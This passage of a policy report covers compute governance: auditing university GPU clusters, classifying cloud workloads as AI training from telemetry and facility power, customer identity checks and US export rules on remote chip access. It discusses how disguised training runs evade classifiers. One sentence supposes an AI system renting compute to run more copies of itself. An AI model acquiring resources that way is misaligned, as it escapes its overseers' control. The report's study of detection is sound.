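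Weakley and colleagues took a more manual approach and published no accuracy figure. They collected the names and locations of 645 programs that had run in GPU jobs at Indiana, and a panel of experts used these and the project descriptions to decide which programs were used for AI work, including both training and inference. The panel classified 53% of the programs as AI work, and those programs accounted for about 63% of the running time.

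The Indiana data also show why program names are of limited use to an auditor. Python scripts accounted for over 99% of the running time of AI programs, and the log entry for a student exercise looks much the same as one for a large language model. Users had installed most of the software themselves, so the centre had no list to consult. Project descriptions were often more helpful.

### A case of misuse

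In a 2014 report to Congress, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation described a researcher who had used over $150,000 worth of foundation-supported computer time at two universities to mine bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000. The universities uncovered the case through their own investigations, and both concluded that he had no authorisation, though he said he had been running tests.

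The researcher had access to the machines, so an identity check would not have stopped him. He and the two universities disagreed about what he had permission to do, which is why an audit needs a record of the approved purpose as well as the log.

Cryptocurrency mining may also be easier to recognise than an undeclared training run. *Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines* (2019), from a US national laboratory, describes a classifier that separates illicit programs from authorised ones by their signatures. On most research machines nobody has a legitimate reason to mine, so a match with mining software is evidence of misuse. But many authorised jobs are AI training, and an unauthorised training run would look much like them.

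### Apertus as a test case

Apertus is a useful example because its developers published most of what an auditor would ask for. They estimate that the main run on Alps took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours.

On 4,096 GPUs, more than a third of Alps, 6 million GPU-hours takes 61 days of uninterrupted work. No auditor would overlook a project of that size, but single jobs would be less revealing. If Alps had the same 48-hour limit as Perlmutter, the run would need at least 31 successive jobs, and each restart after a crash would add another job record. Each full-length job would contribute about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the total.

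It would be harder to establish whether the follow-up model, Apertus 1.5, is below the European threshold. Its total after continued pre-training is roughly 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves room for another 1.6 × 10^24, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours at the original run's efficiency. The project's allocation included about 7 million GPU-hours beyond the logged training segments, and some of those went on post-training, which counts towards the threshold. An auditor would therefore want to see how the project used those hours before accepting that the model is below the threshold.

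### Computers and people outside the scheduler

The central log covers only the central machine, but university groups often buy their own GPU servers with grant money and keep them in a department's server room or a laboratory. These servers may have no scheduler or accounting log. The auditor can look for them in purchase records and equipment inventories, and a department's electricity use can show whether a server has been busy. Working out who used it is much harder, since the only evidence may be login records and files left on the disks.

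Cloud credits are harder to trace. A company may give them directly to one professor, whose group then opens its own account with a cloud provider. The provider holds the usage records, and the university may not have a copy of the bill because it never had to pay one. If the grant went through a public programme such as NAIRR, that programme should at least have a list of recipients.

Slurm records account names, which don't always identify the person using the account. Groups sometimes share one login for automated work, and a whole class may share one account. A visiting collaborator from another university or a company can usually get an account if a local professor sponsors it, and that account may stay open after the visit ends. An auditor should ask for the list of sponsors together with the log, because otherwise a visitor's work for an outside employer will look like the host group's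 research.

Universities also have few people whose job is to look for large AI training runs. The staff who run the machines mostly support users and keep the equipment working. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) reports that staff at many of the participating centres still looked through job data themselves to find faulty or wasteful jobs. One centre had dashboards that flagged jobs that reserved GPU nodes without using the GPUs. A large training run that uses its GPUs well would pass such a check.

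Project leaders could do some of the auditing. Purdue University's research computing centre, RCAC, lets group managers check their account's usage. A manager who had to review the group's largest jobs every few months would recognise most of them immediately and could explain them better than an outside auditor.

Academic researchers want to publish, and when they describe a new model they normally report its size, its training data and the machine it ran on. An auditor can therefore also compare the largest projects in the log with the papers, theses and released models that came out of them. This works less well for recent runs, which may not be published yet, and for failed runs, which may never be.

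### Research exemptions and a proposal to register clusters

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research and development work on a model before it reaches the market. A university could therefore train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, keep it for its own research and have no obligations to the Commission under the Act. If the university releases the model for general use in the EU, these exclusions no longer apply, even if the weights are free to download. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the models count as having systemic risk. An auditor in Europe therefore needs to know what happened to the model after training, which the cluster's records don't show.

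In New York, the RAISE Act's exemption for universities depends on who is doing the work and why. If a company trained a commercial model on a university cluster under a partnership agreement, the exemption presumably wouldn't cover the company. The project account and the sponsor's name would then matter more to an auditor than the location of the chips. Few academic machines could reach the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. JUPITER would need about four months to reach it with every GPU on the same job.

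A treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would base registration on hardware, covering any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. By 16-bit speed, that is 51 A100s, or thirteen of Perlmutter's 1,792 GPU nodes. All the machines in the table above would have to be registered, including the campus clusters that would need years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Indiana's older Carbonate system would be exempt because its 104 V100s and 16 even older P100s come to about 13 H100-equivalents.

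The proposal would also apply to some of the laboratory servers that universities now find hard to track. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and adding a third would exceed it. One server with eight of the newer B300 chips is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so it could exceed the limit on its own if the treaty treats a single server as a cluster. A university would need an inventory of GPUs across all its departments to know whether it was complying.

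## Telling AI training from other work on rented chips

Cloud customers mostly don't have to explain what they will do with the computing time they rent, though researchers who want time on a public machine usually do. Someone who rents a thousand accelerators could be training a model, serving a finished one to the public, rendering a film or simulating the weather, and the bill would look the same. A provider that wants to find the training runs has to infer the type of work from its records and telemetry, which researchers call workload classification.

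### What a provider can see

Leaving aside the customer's identity, Heim and colleagues sort a provider's data into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | Type and number of chips ordered, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the job would probably run less efficiently |
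| Chip | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some providers collect it | Yes, but the job would probably run less efficiently |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | Normally not | Depends on how the provider checks |

A provider can rule out most customers from billing records alone. A customer who never rented more than eight chips at once can't have done a large training run on them. For larger customers, the provider has to look at how the machines behaved. Heim and colleagues held six interviews with commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024, and concluded that providers often already collect cluster and chip data to improve their service.

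Providers cannot easily collect chip data from every rental. In an ordinary rental, the customer's software runs on top of a layer that the provider controls, and the provider can read the chips' counters from there. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, so chip data is hard to collect, although the provider still runs the network.

Training changes a model's weights and inference doesn't, so the most direct test would be to check whether the weights in a chip's memory change. Heim and colleagues list this as not currently possible. Reading the customer's code would also settle the question, but providers don't do that unless it's required by law or needed to keep the cluster running. Some newer chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove facts about a job without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this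 approach in commercial use. Without it, a provider has to infer from side effects whether a job is training.

### Why training leaves a mark

Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic and energy as inference on the same text.

A provider can make only limited use of that ratio because it doesn't know how much text the chips processed. A customer who uses three times as much energy as another may simply have three times as many users.

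Timing is more informative. The chips in a large training run pause after every step to combine their results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, which repeats about once a second. Calculation takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% while the chips synchronise. Inference for the public has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the serving software adds and removes them at every step.

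Training also tends to keep the chips busy at a constant level for weeks, with little internet traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

Other work can look like AI training. A climate simulation also runs many chips at high power for a long time, and Ansari lists it with molecular dynamics and financial modelling as work that can't be distinguished from training by power use alone. A company that uses a finished model to summarise a million documents overnight will keep its chips busy with no public traffic. Classifiers therefore work better when they combine several signs.

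### A rule with three limits

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a rule simple enough to apply by hand. The provider first asks the customer what the job is. If the customer says it is training, the provider records it as training and the check ends, so honest developers never have to rely on a classifier's accuracy.

Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with fixed thresholds: the total operations the chips could have performed, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines. The provider labels the job "training" if all three figures reach their thresholds, "potentially training" if one or two do, and "non-training" if none do.

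The limits are deliberately low. Where the law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24, because several smaller jobs may be parts of one run. They would set the speed limit low enough that anyone staying below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, which would be out of date by then. For a run of 10^26 operations in three years, that is about 10^18 operations a second, or the 16-bit peak of roughly 1,070 H100s. They tie the bandwidth limit to the speed of current connections between GPUs but don't give a number. One example is the 100 gigabits a second that President Biden's executive order used in its definition of a large cluster.

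With those limits, the rule would classify four invented jobs like this:

| Job | Possible operations | Operations per second | Traffic between machines | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a language model on 2,048 H100s for 30 days | 5.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^18 | Above the limit | Training |
| Running a chatbot on 2,048 H100s for 30 days | 5.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^18 | Below | Potentially training |
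| Simulating the climate on 512 H100s for 5 days | 2.2 × 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^17 | Above | Potentially training |
| Rendering a film on 64 H100s for 2 days | 1.1 × 10^22 | 6.3 × 10^16 | Below | Non-training |

Two of the three harmless jobs need a closer look. If the provider measured the network's capacity instead of its traffic, the rule would label the chatbot "training", because the chatbot customer rented the same machines as the training customer.

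Long-running services cause another problem. If the provider counts a whole service as one job, a company that runs a model on just 100 H100s reaches 10^24 possible operations after about four months. Most sizeable, steady customers would eventually end up in the middle category.

Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider a missed training run much worse than an unnecessary inspection. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training and few customers can afford it, so there would be few inspections. They argue that a customer can disguise a job by adding activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. This seems right for total operations, as long as the provider sees the whole job. It is less certain for bandwidth, because some newer training methods exchange much less data. A large run using one of these methods would still exceed the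 other two limits.

Heim and colleagues are more worried about false alarms. They think even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of a provider wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different consequences of a flag. A high false-alarm rate is tolerable if a flag only leads the provider to ask the customer a question, but not if it leads straight to a government report. Heim and colleagues themselves suggest combining automatic classification with customers' declarations, and following up when the classification is uncertain.

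### Classifying a job from nine counters

The rule with three limits ignores how a job behaves from one second to the next. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses this information. It needs nine measurements that Nvidia GPUs already provide:

- how busy the chip is, and how busy its memory is
- how much memory is in use
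- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the rates at which the chip sends data to the rest of the computer and receives it

The software takes one reading a second, which doesn't measurably slow the job. It calculates 166 statistics from each 30-second window, including the average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. A random forest then classifies the window. In the version intended for practical use, one forest detects whether the job is AI, and a second distinguishes training from inference. The second forest uses only patterns over time, not absolute levels of power or memory use, so it depends less on the model of chip.

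A separate experiment shows why the patterns matter. Rahman and Tajdari chose kinds of non-training work that might resemble training, ran 286 configurations on an H100, and measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio was in the same range as for training, so a provider that relied on a fixed limit for this ratio would have flagged these harmless jobs.

The main study consisted of 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle machines. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised.

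The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs outside its training data. It identified 98.9% of the windows of AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed its accuracy.

The classifier also worked on GPU models that were not in its training data. When the researchers left out all the data from one GPU model and tested the classifier on that model, accuracy on undisguised work was above 99% in every case. This depended on having a variety of chips in the training data. Classifiers trained on data from a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

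The 98.2% figure is for new runs, mostly of kinds of work that were in the classifier's training data. The researchers also tested it on unfamiliar kinds of work and on disguised training runs from 20 families of evasion strategy.

| What the classifier faced | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary work of a kind left out of its training data | 97.6% accuracy |
| Disguised training, after learning only from ordinary work | 0–100% detected, depending on the disguise |
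| Disguised training, after learning from examples of the same disguise | 100% detected |
| A new disguise, designed without access to the classifier | 59–100% detected, 95.2% on average |
| A new disguise, designed by someone who had studied the classifier | 43% for one family, 87% for the other |
| A new disguise for training spread over several GPUs in one machine | 99.6–100% detected |

A classifier that has learned only from ordinary jobs is therefore not much use against someone trying to hide. It becomes good at detecting a disguise once it has learned from examples of it, and some of that ability carries over to new disguises. A provider would have to keep testing and retraining its classifier, and keep its details secret. The evidence for the hardest cases is also limited, since the family with 43% detection had only three variants.

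Earlier classifiers, such as those built on the MIT Supercloud data, dealt only with jobs that nobody had tried to hide. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no one had yet systematically tested classification against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari ran such a test, but they designed both the disguises and the defence. They have invited others to try to defeat the classifier, which would be a more convincing test.

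### From eight chips to thousands

The experiments were tiny compared with the runs that regulators care about. They used about 117 GPU-hours in total, which a cluster of 1,024 chips would use in less than seven minutes. The average run lasted under three minutes, and no run used more than one machine or eight GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari think that training across many machines will probably still look very different from other work, because the chips have to communicate so much. Kimpson and colleagues provide some support for this. On a single A100, the repeating cycle of training changed the power draw by only a few watts out of about 370, and the deep, regular drops come from many chips waiting for each other. Applying this result to thousands of chips is still an extrapolation from eight, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

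Which harmless jobs are tested matters just as much, because the false-alarm rate depends on them. The study didn't include inference for many users at once, large data-processing jobs or predictive analytics, all of which are common in real data centres. A provider whose customers mostly run chatbots can't assume that its false-alarm rate would be 3.06%. The tests also covered only Nvidia GPUs released since 2020, so they don't show whether the method works on Google's or Amazon's own chips.

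The classifier also relies on readings that nobody has falsified. This is a fairly reasonable assumption for rented chips, since the customer normally controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system or hardware. The assumption is much weaker when the provider itself is under suspicion, for example because it trains its own models. A provider that controls all the software could send a regulator false readings.

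Rahman and Tajdari say that chips would then need three protections: a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with, a digital signature on the readings from a key built into the hardware, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Existing counters weren't designed for this. Ansari points out that Nvidia intended the H100's counters for debugging and that they are accessible through the chip's firmware. Ansari also cites an estimate that secure metering on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

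Measuring power at the wall can provide a partial check in the meantime. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power readings with a smart plug's readings at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. For ordinary work, the two rose and fell almost watt for watt. Some of the disguised runs drew noticeably more power at the wall than the GPU's readings showed, because they kept the computer's main processor busy.

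### Measuring the power of a whole facility

Kimpson and colleagues rely entirely on outside measurement and use no data from the chips. They imagine an inspector with a tamper-proof meter on a data centre's power supply. The operator says the facility is doing inference, and the inspector wants to know whether it is training a model instead.

They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the power draw. One main job used 90% of the power available for AI work, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The main job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the other half. Each test used a five-minute recording, or trace.

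The detector cuts the power trace into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for a strong oscillation that continues from piece to piece and changes frequency only slowly. Sonar operators use the same technique, as do astronomers looking for gravitational waves.

Following the changes is important because the rhythm of a real training run varies. An overheated chip or a congested network link, for example, can slow the whole run. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it varied moderately. The new detector found every run with moderate variation and 96% at the highest level tested. Both tests had a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute trace.

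The meter can be ordinary, but it should take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so the once-a-second counters in Rahman and Tajdari's study would be too slow for this method, as would the ten-second readings from Perlmutter.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. The detector found at least 95% of the disguised runs at 43 of those settings. Their most effective disguise, a variant they tried separately, hid the training in 73% of five-minute traces.

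Real training runs last much longer than five minutes, so an inspector can combine evidence from several five-minute traces. For each trace, the inspector estimates p, the share of 5,000 simulated inference traces that scored at least as high. The inspector also keeps a running total, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1/(2√p) after every trace. A trace with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while an average one multiplies it by about 0.7. The test raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. Two traces that both beat all 5,000 simulations are enough, so a run with no disguise could trigger the alarm within ten minutes.

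Against the most effective disguise, this method caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching longer would have caught few of the rest, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence didn't build up on average.

In a small experiment, a training run disguised in this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. If this held for large models, a developer would need nearly twice the compute to hide a run. But the experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, and nobody knows whether the increase is similar for models thousands of times larger.

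The study's main weakness is its simulated data. The training half of the simulation comes from an earlier model based on published measurements. The team built the inference half itself and hasn't compared it with recordings from a real service. They deliberately made the inference noisy so that the detector's task wouldn't be easy, but the false-alarm rate is reliable only if real inference resembles theirs. Ansari complained in April 2026 that no published study had measured false alarms for power-based detection, and the figures that now exist cover only simulated buildings.

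The detector also responds to steady rhythms in the right range that training didn't cause. Inference on a large batch of documents could produce one, as could a scientific program that repeats a loop. On a single A100, the chip's power management produced an oscillation at about 0.4 cycles a second whenever the load varied. An inspector could keep a list of such sources for each facility, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments, but would need access to the hardware to compile it.

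A meter on the whole building is also poorly suited to an ordinary cloud data centre, where hundreds of customers may share the supply. The detector found every run in tests where the main job's share of the load was as low as 20%, but it can't identify the customer. It would be more useful for checking a company that has a whole facility to itself. Meters closer to the chips can be more specific. Kimpson and colleagues cite Gargiulo and Kulp, who used a very fast probe on a GPU's power cables to distinguish training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy, but few providers are likely to fit such a probe to every chip.

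### How many of the flags would be real

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly all the jobs are harmless. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 harmless jobs and one undeclared training run. It would wrongly flag about 306 jobs at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, or 10 at a rate of 0.1%. If the test with the lower rate has an 87% chance of catching the training run, it would average 0.87 correct flags for every 10 false ones. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

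The provider can improve on this by running the classifier only on jobs that are large enough to matter. If billing records reduce the 10,000 harmless jobs to 100, the same tests look much better:

| Harmless jobs checked | False-alarm rate | Expected false flags | Chance of catching the one real run | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3.06% | 306 | 98.9% | 0.3% |
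| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 87% | 8% |
| 100 | 3.06% | 3 | 98.9% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 87% | 90% |

Size is therefore the best thing to check first, because checking it takes almost no effort and customers can hardly falsify it. A provider could follow up three false alarms with a few emails, but would need a dedicated team to follow up 306.

The table applies each published rate to a whole job, which isn't quite right. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% is the rate for a single 30-second window. A harmless day-long job would have 2,880 of these windows, and the classifier would flag about 88 of them. If one flagged window were enough to flag the job, nearly every long job would be flagged.

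The provider could instead flag a job only when most of its windows look like training. This would remove almost all the false alarms if the errors were scattered at random, but they probably aren't, because an unusual program that looks like training in one window is likely to look like it in the next. To know its real false-alarm rate, the provider would have to measure what share of its own customers' harmless jobs the system flagged, counting whole jobs rather than windows.

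Kimpson and colleagues' 1% false-alarm rate is for a five-minute trace, which would mean about three false alarms a day at every innocent facility. Their 0.1% rate is for a continuous period of observation, which they tested over 24 hours. It applies to a whole facility rather than one customer's job, so 10,000 "jobs" in the table would be 10,000 separate days of watching a facility, or about 27 facilities for a year with the test restarted daily. In principle, an inspector who never restarted the test would get fewer false alarms, because the 0.1% limit holds however long the observation lasts. That guarantee assumes that false alarms in different traces are independent, which may not be true of a real building.

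The 0.1% false-alarm rate is also a target. In 2,000 simulated days without the main training run, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. This is consistent with the target, but at 0.15% the provider in the example would have 15 false flags instead of 10, and only about 5% of all flags would be real.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability that a job is training, and the user chooses how high it must be to flag the job. A regulator looking for secret training runs might accept many false alarms in order to miss very few runs. A cloud company would probably want fewer false alarms because it has to keep its customers.

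### Which model, what purpose, and reinforcement learning

Even if the classifier correctly identifies a job as training, the provider still doesn't know which model the customer is training, what the model is for, or whether last month's job was part of training the same model. A company training a model to read X-rays and a company training one to write malware could use the same software on the same chips, and their power draw and network traffic would look alike. Whether the model is dangerous depends largely on its training data and what it can do when finished, and the telemetry shows neither.

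A positive result isn't evidence of a violation either. Many customers train small models, and no law requires them to tell anyone. Kimpson and colleagues note that an agreement might allow a facility to do fine-tuning or training below a threshold, and their detector would pick up those runs too. To separate a small permitted run from a large undeclared one, the monitor has to estimate the compute from the chip-hours.

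Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because generating attempts is inference and updating the weights is training. Heim and colleagues put it in a category called enhancement, which they expected to stand out partly because it was small. Their paper predates the growth in post-training that began in late 2024.

The newer studies don't fill the gap. None of the 867 training runs that Rahman and Tajdari list is described as reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for a cycle that repeats about once a second, but a reinforcement-learning job might spend minutes generating attempts before a short burst of updates. If a developer used separate groups of chips for the two tasks, a classifier could well label one group "inference" and the other "training", and both labels would be correct.

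Seferis and Fist's rule avoids part of this problem because it depends mostly on size. A large reinforcement-learning job would reach the limits for total operations and speed, so the rule would label it at least "potentially training". The provider could then ask the customer about it. The customer's answer would also affect the compute estimate, because a provider that counted only the chips a classifier had labelled "training" could leave out most of the compute that went into the model.

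## Identifying the customer and reporting to government

A provider that wants to ask about a large job needs to know who the customer is. The name on the account may belong to a subsidiary, a reseller or a broker, and the company that will own the trained model may have no contract with the provider. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks have done for decades, are the usual way to find out who is behind an account. Since November 2026, US export rules have made these checks a practical necessity for many data centres outside the United States that rent out AI chips.

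### What a check has to establish

A KYC check should establish that the customer legally exists, who owns and controls it, and for whom it is buying the compute. Egan and Heim took their model from US banking law, under which a bank identifies its customers and their owners, looks harder at the risky ones, watches how they use their accounts and reports suspicious activity to the government. They suggested that providers of large-scale AI compute collect similar information:

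| Question | What the provider would collect | How it could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the company exist? | Name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, directors, tax number | Government company registers |
| Who owns and controls it? | Names, birth dates, nationalities, addresses and identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners | Registers, sanctions lists and export-control lists |
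| What is the compute for, and who else will use it? | A general statement of purpose; details of anyone to whom the customer sublets | The type of cluster, its network and the chip-hours ordered |

A beneficial owner is a person who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it, directly or through other companies. Identity and ownership should be fairly easy to document, because companies already give their banks the same paperwork. A customer's purpose is harder to check, and Egan and Heim didn't want providers to check it by reading customers' code or data.

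The provider would keep most of this information in its own files and report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs include a match with the Entity List (companies that US exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods), funding from an unclear source, large data transfers to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

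Some of the suggested signs are weak on their own. One is a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern, which would also apply to many ordinary academics with a start-up. A provider that reported every such customer would mostly be reporting harmless ones.

Egan and Heim mention that an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself, for example to run more copies of itself. The check could also catch this kind of customer, because it would have no incorporation papers to show.

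### A compute line and early warnings

Egan and Heim wanted these checks only for very large customers. They proposed a threshold based on total FLOP, initially set at about the training compute of GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023. Only a handful of models would have reached it. The government would review the threshold regularly, lowering it if training became more efficient or raising it if society became better at managing the risks.

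Many contracts state how much compute the customer is buying, so the provider can do the check before the work starts. For customers who add chips as they go, the provider would keep a running total and begin the check before they reached the threshold.

The warning time depends on the size of the cluster. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the provider begins the check when a customer has used half that amount. At 40% utilisation, a customer with 4,096 H100s reaches the halfway point in about 36 days, which leaves the provider another 36 days to verify who owns the customer. A customer with 16,384 H100s reaches it in nine days. Nine more days is not long to trace the owners of a company with shareholders in several countries, so for orders of that size the provider should finish the check before granting access to the chips.

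The running total includes inference as well as training, so exceeding the threshold is a good reason to check a customer's identity but not to report that the customer trained a large model.

The banking precedent is only partly encouraging. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but it also led some customers to split up transactions to stay below the reporting threshold of $10,000 a day. Egan and Heim expected some developers to divide their projects in the same way.

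Banks also have an international body, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards and publicly names countries that don't apply them. Compute providers have no comparable body, so a developer that dislikes one country's checks can look for a provider in another.

### Where identity gets lost

Even a careful check of the direct customer can miss the company for which a run takes place.

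| Arrangement | Who signs the provider's contract | Who knows the real user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reselling | The reseller | The reseller, from its own customer files |
| Renting through a subsidiary | A local company | The parent company, and perhaps a company register |
| Buying through a broker | The broker, or a customer whom the broker introduced | The broker, at least in part |
| Training a model for a client | The company that runs the job | That company, from its contract with the client |

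Suppose a data centre in Malaysia leases 1,000 H100s to a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company rents them to a software firm in Tokyo, which is training a model for a retailer in Shenzhen. Even if each company keeps accurate and complete records on its own customer, only the software firm knows about the retailer. To learn about the retailer, the data centre would need contracts that require each company to pass on information about its customers.

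Subsidiaries are hard to screen even when the provider knows exactly who they are. On 29 September 2025, a US rule automatically extended the restrictions on Entity List companies to any firm in which they held at least 50%. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, suspended the rule that November as part of trade negotiations with China. The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a further document extending the suspension. While the suspension lasts, a provider can search the Entity List for a customer's name and find nothing, even if the customer is a wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company.

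The ownership tests also have different cut-offs. If one Chinese investor holds 30% of a Singapore company and many small funds outside China hold the rest, the investor is a beneficial owner under the 25% definition. But the stake is too small for the suspended 50% rule, and it doesn't make the company's headquarters or parent Chinese. A provider needs to record the actual shareholdings, because a yes-or-no answer about foreign ownership will be wrong under at least one of these tests.

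### The proposals of 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners of computing clusters had to report any capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud companies with foreign customers.

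BIS announced that proposal on 29 January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal was close to what Egan and Heim had wanted, but it left out domestic customers.

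A separate proposal in September 2024 would have required developers and cluster owners in the United States to report every quarter on their large training runs and clusters, including their plans for the next six months, how they protected model weights, and the results of safety tests.

The two proposals would rarely have given the government two reports about the same training run, because one covered foreign customers and the other covered mainly American companies. An official who doubted an American developer's report would have had no routine report from the developer's cloud provider to compare it with.

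Neither proposal had become a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The customer checks were also based on Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed in January 2021. The revocation left that order in place, so it removed the basis for requiring reports on foreign training runs but not for verifying foreign customers' identities.

### How export controls came to cover rented chips

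From 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China and to Chinese companies elsewhere. In October 2023, BIS barred exporters from sending such chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, but it didn't expressly say whether this included renting out computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and that data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips themselves.

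BIS tried several ways to get information about such customers. In 2024, it created an approval programme for foreign data centres. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to provide a list of current and potential customers unless the law prevented it. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre would train models for companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the concern was possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made strict KYC procedures a condition for some chip exports to China, to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

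### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. It took effect on publication three days later (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS takes comments until mid-January 2027.

The main provision is a new section, 744.24, of the US export regulations. A data centre operator outside the United States can work out whether it needs a licence by asking four questions:

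1. Does it use advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, that are subject to US export controls?
2. Is it providing computing power to or for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo?
3. Does that computing power exceed 12 million "aggregate total processing performance"?
4. Is any of it for something other than a commercial recommender system?

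If all four answers are yes, someone needs a BIS licence. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries on the list, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

The licence requirement applies to the company that exports the chips and to whoever has them afterwards. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this includes an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres run by US companies are not exempt. If an operator later starts using chips for a restricted customer, this counts as a new transfer of the hardware under the rule. A takeover could presumably have the same effect. If a Chinese group bought a tenant already renting 1,000 H100s, the operator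 might need a licence even though neither the chips nor the work had changed.

The rule also covers access through intermediaries. In the example above, the Malaysian data centre could need a licence because of the retailer in Shenzhen, even though the two have no dealings with each other. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the rule covers customers who train or provide models for companies in the listed countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may have to find out who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

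The recommender exception covers software "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. Somebody also has to make sure the customer uses the chips for nothing else, which again raises the difficulty of telling one kind of job from another. A retailer could train a recommender system one month and a chatbot the next on the same machines. The exception would then no longer apply, but the ownership records would not change.

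### What 12 million TPP means

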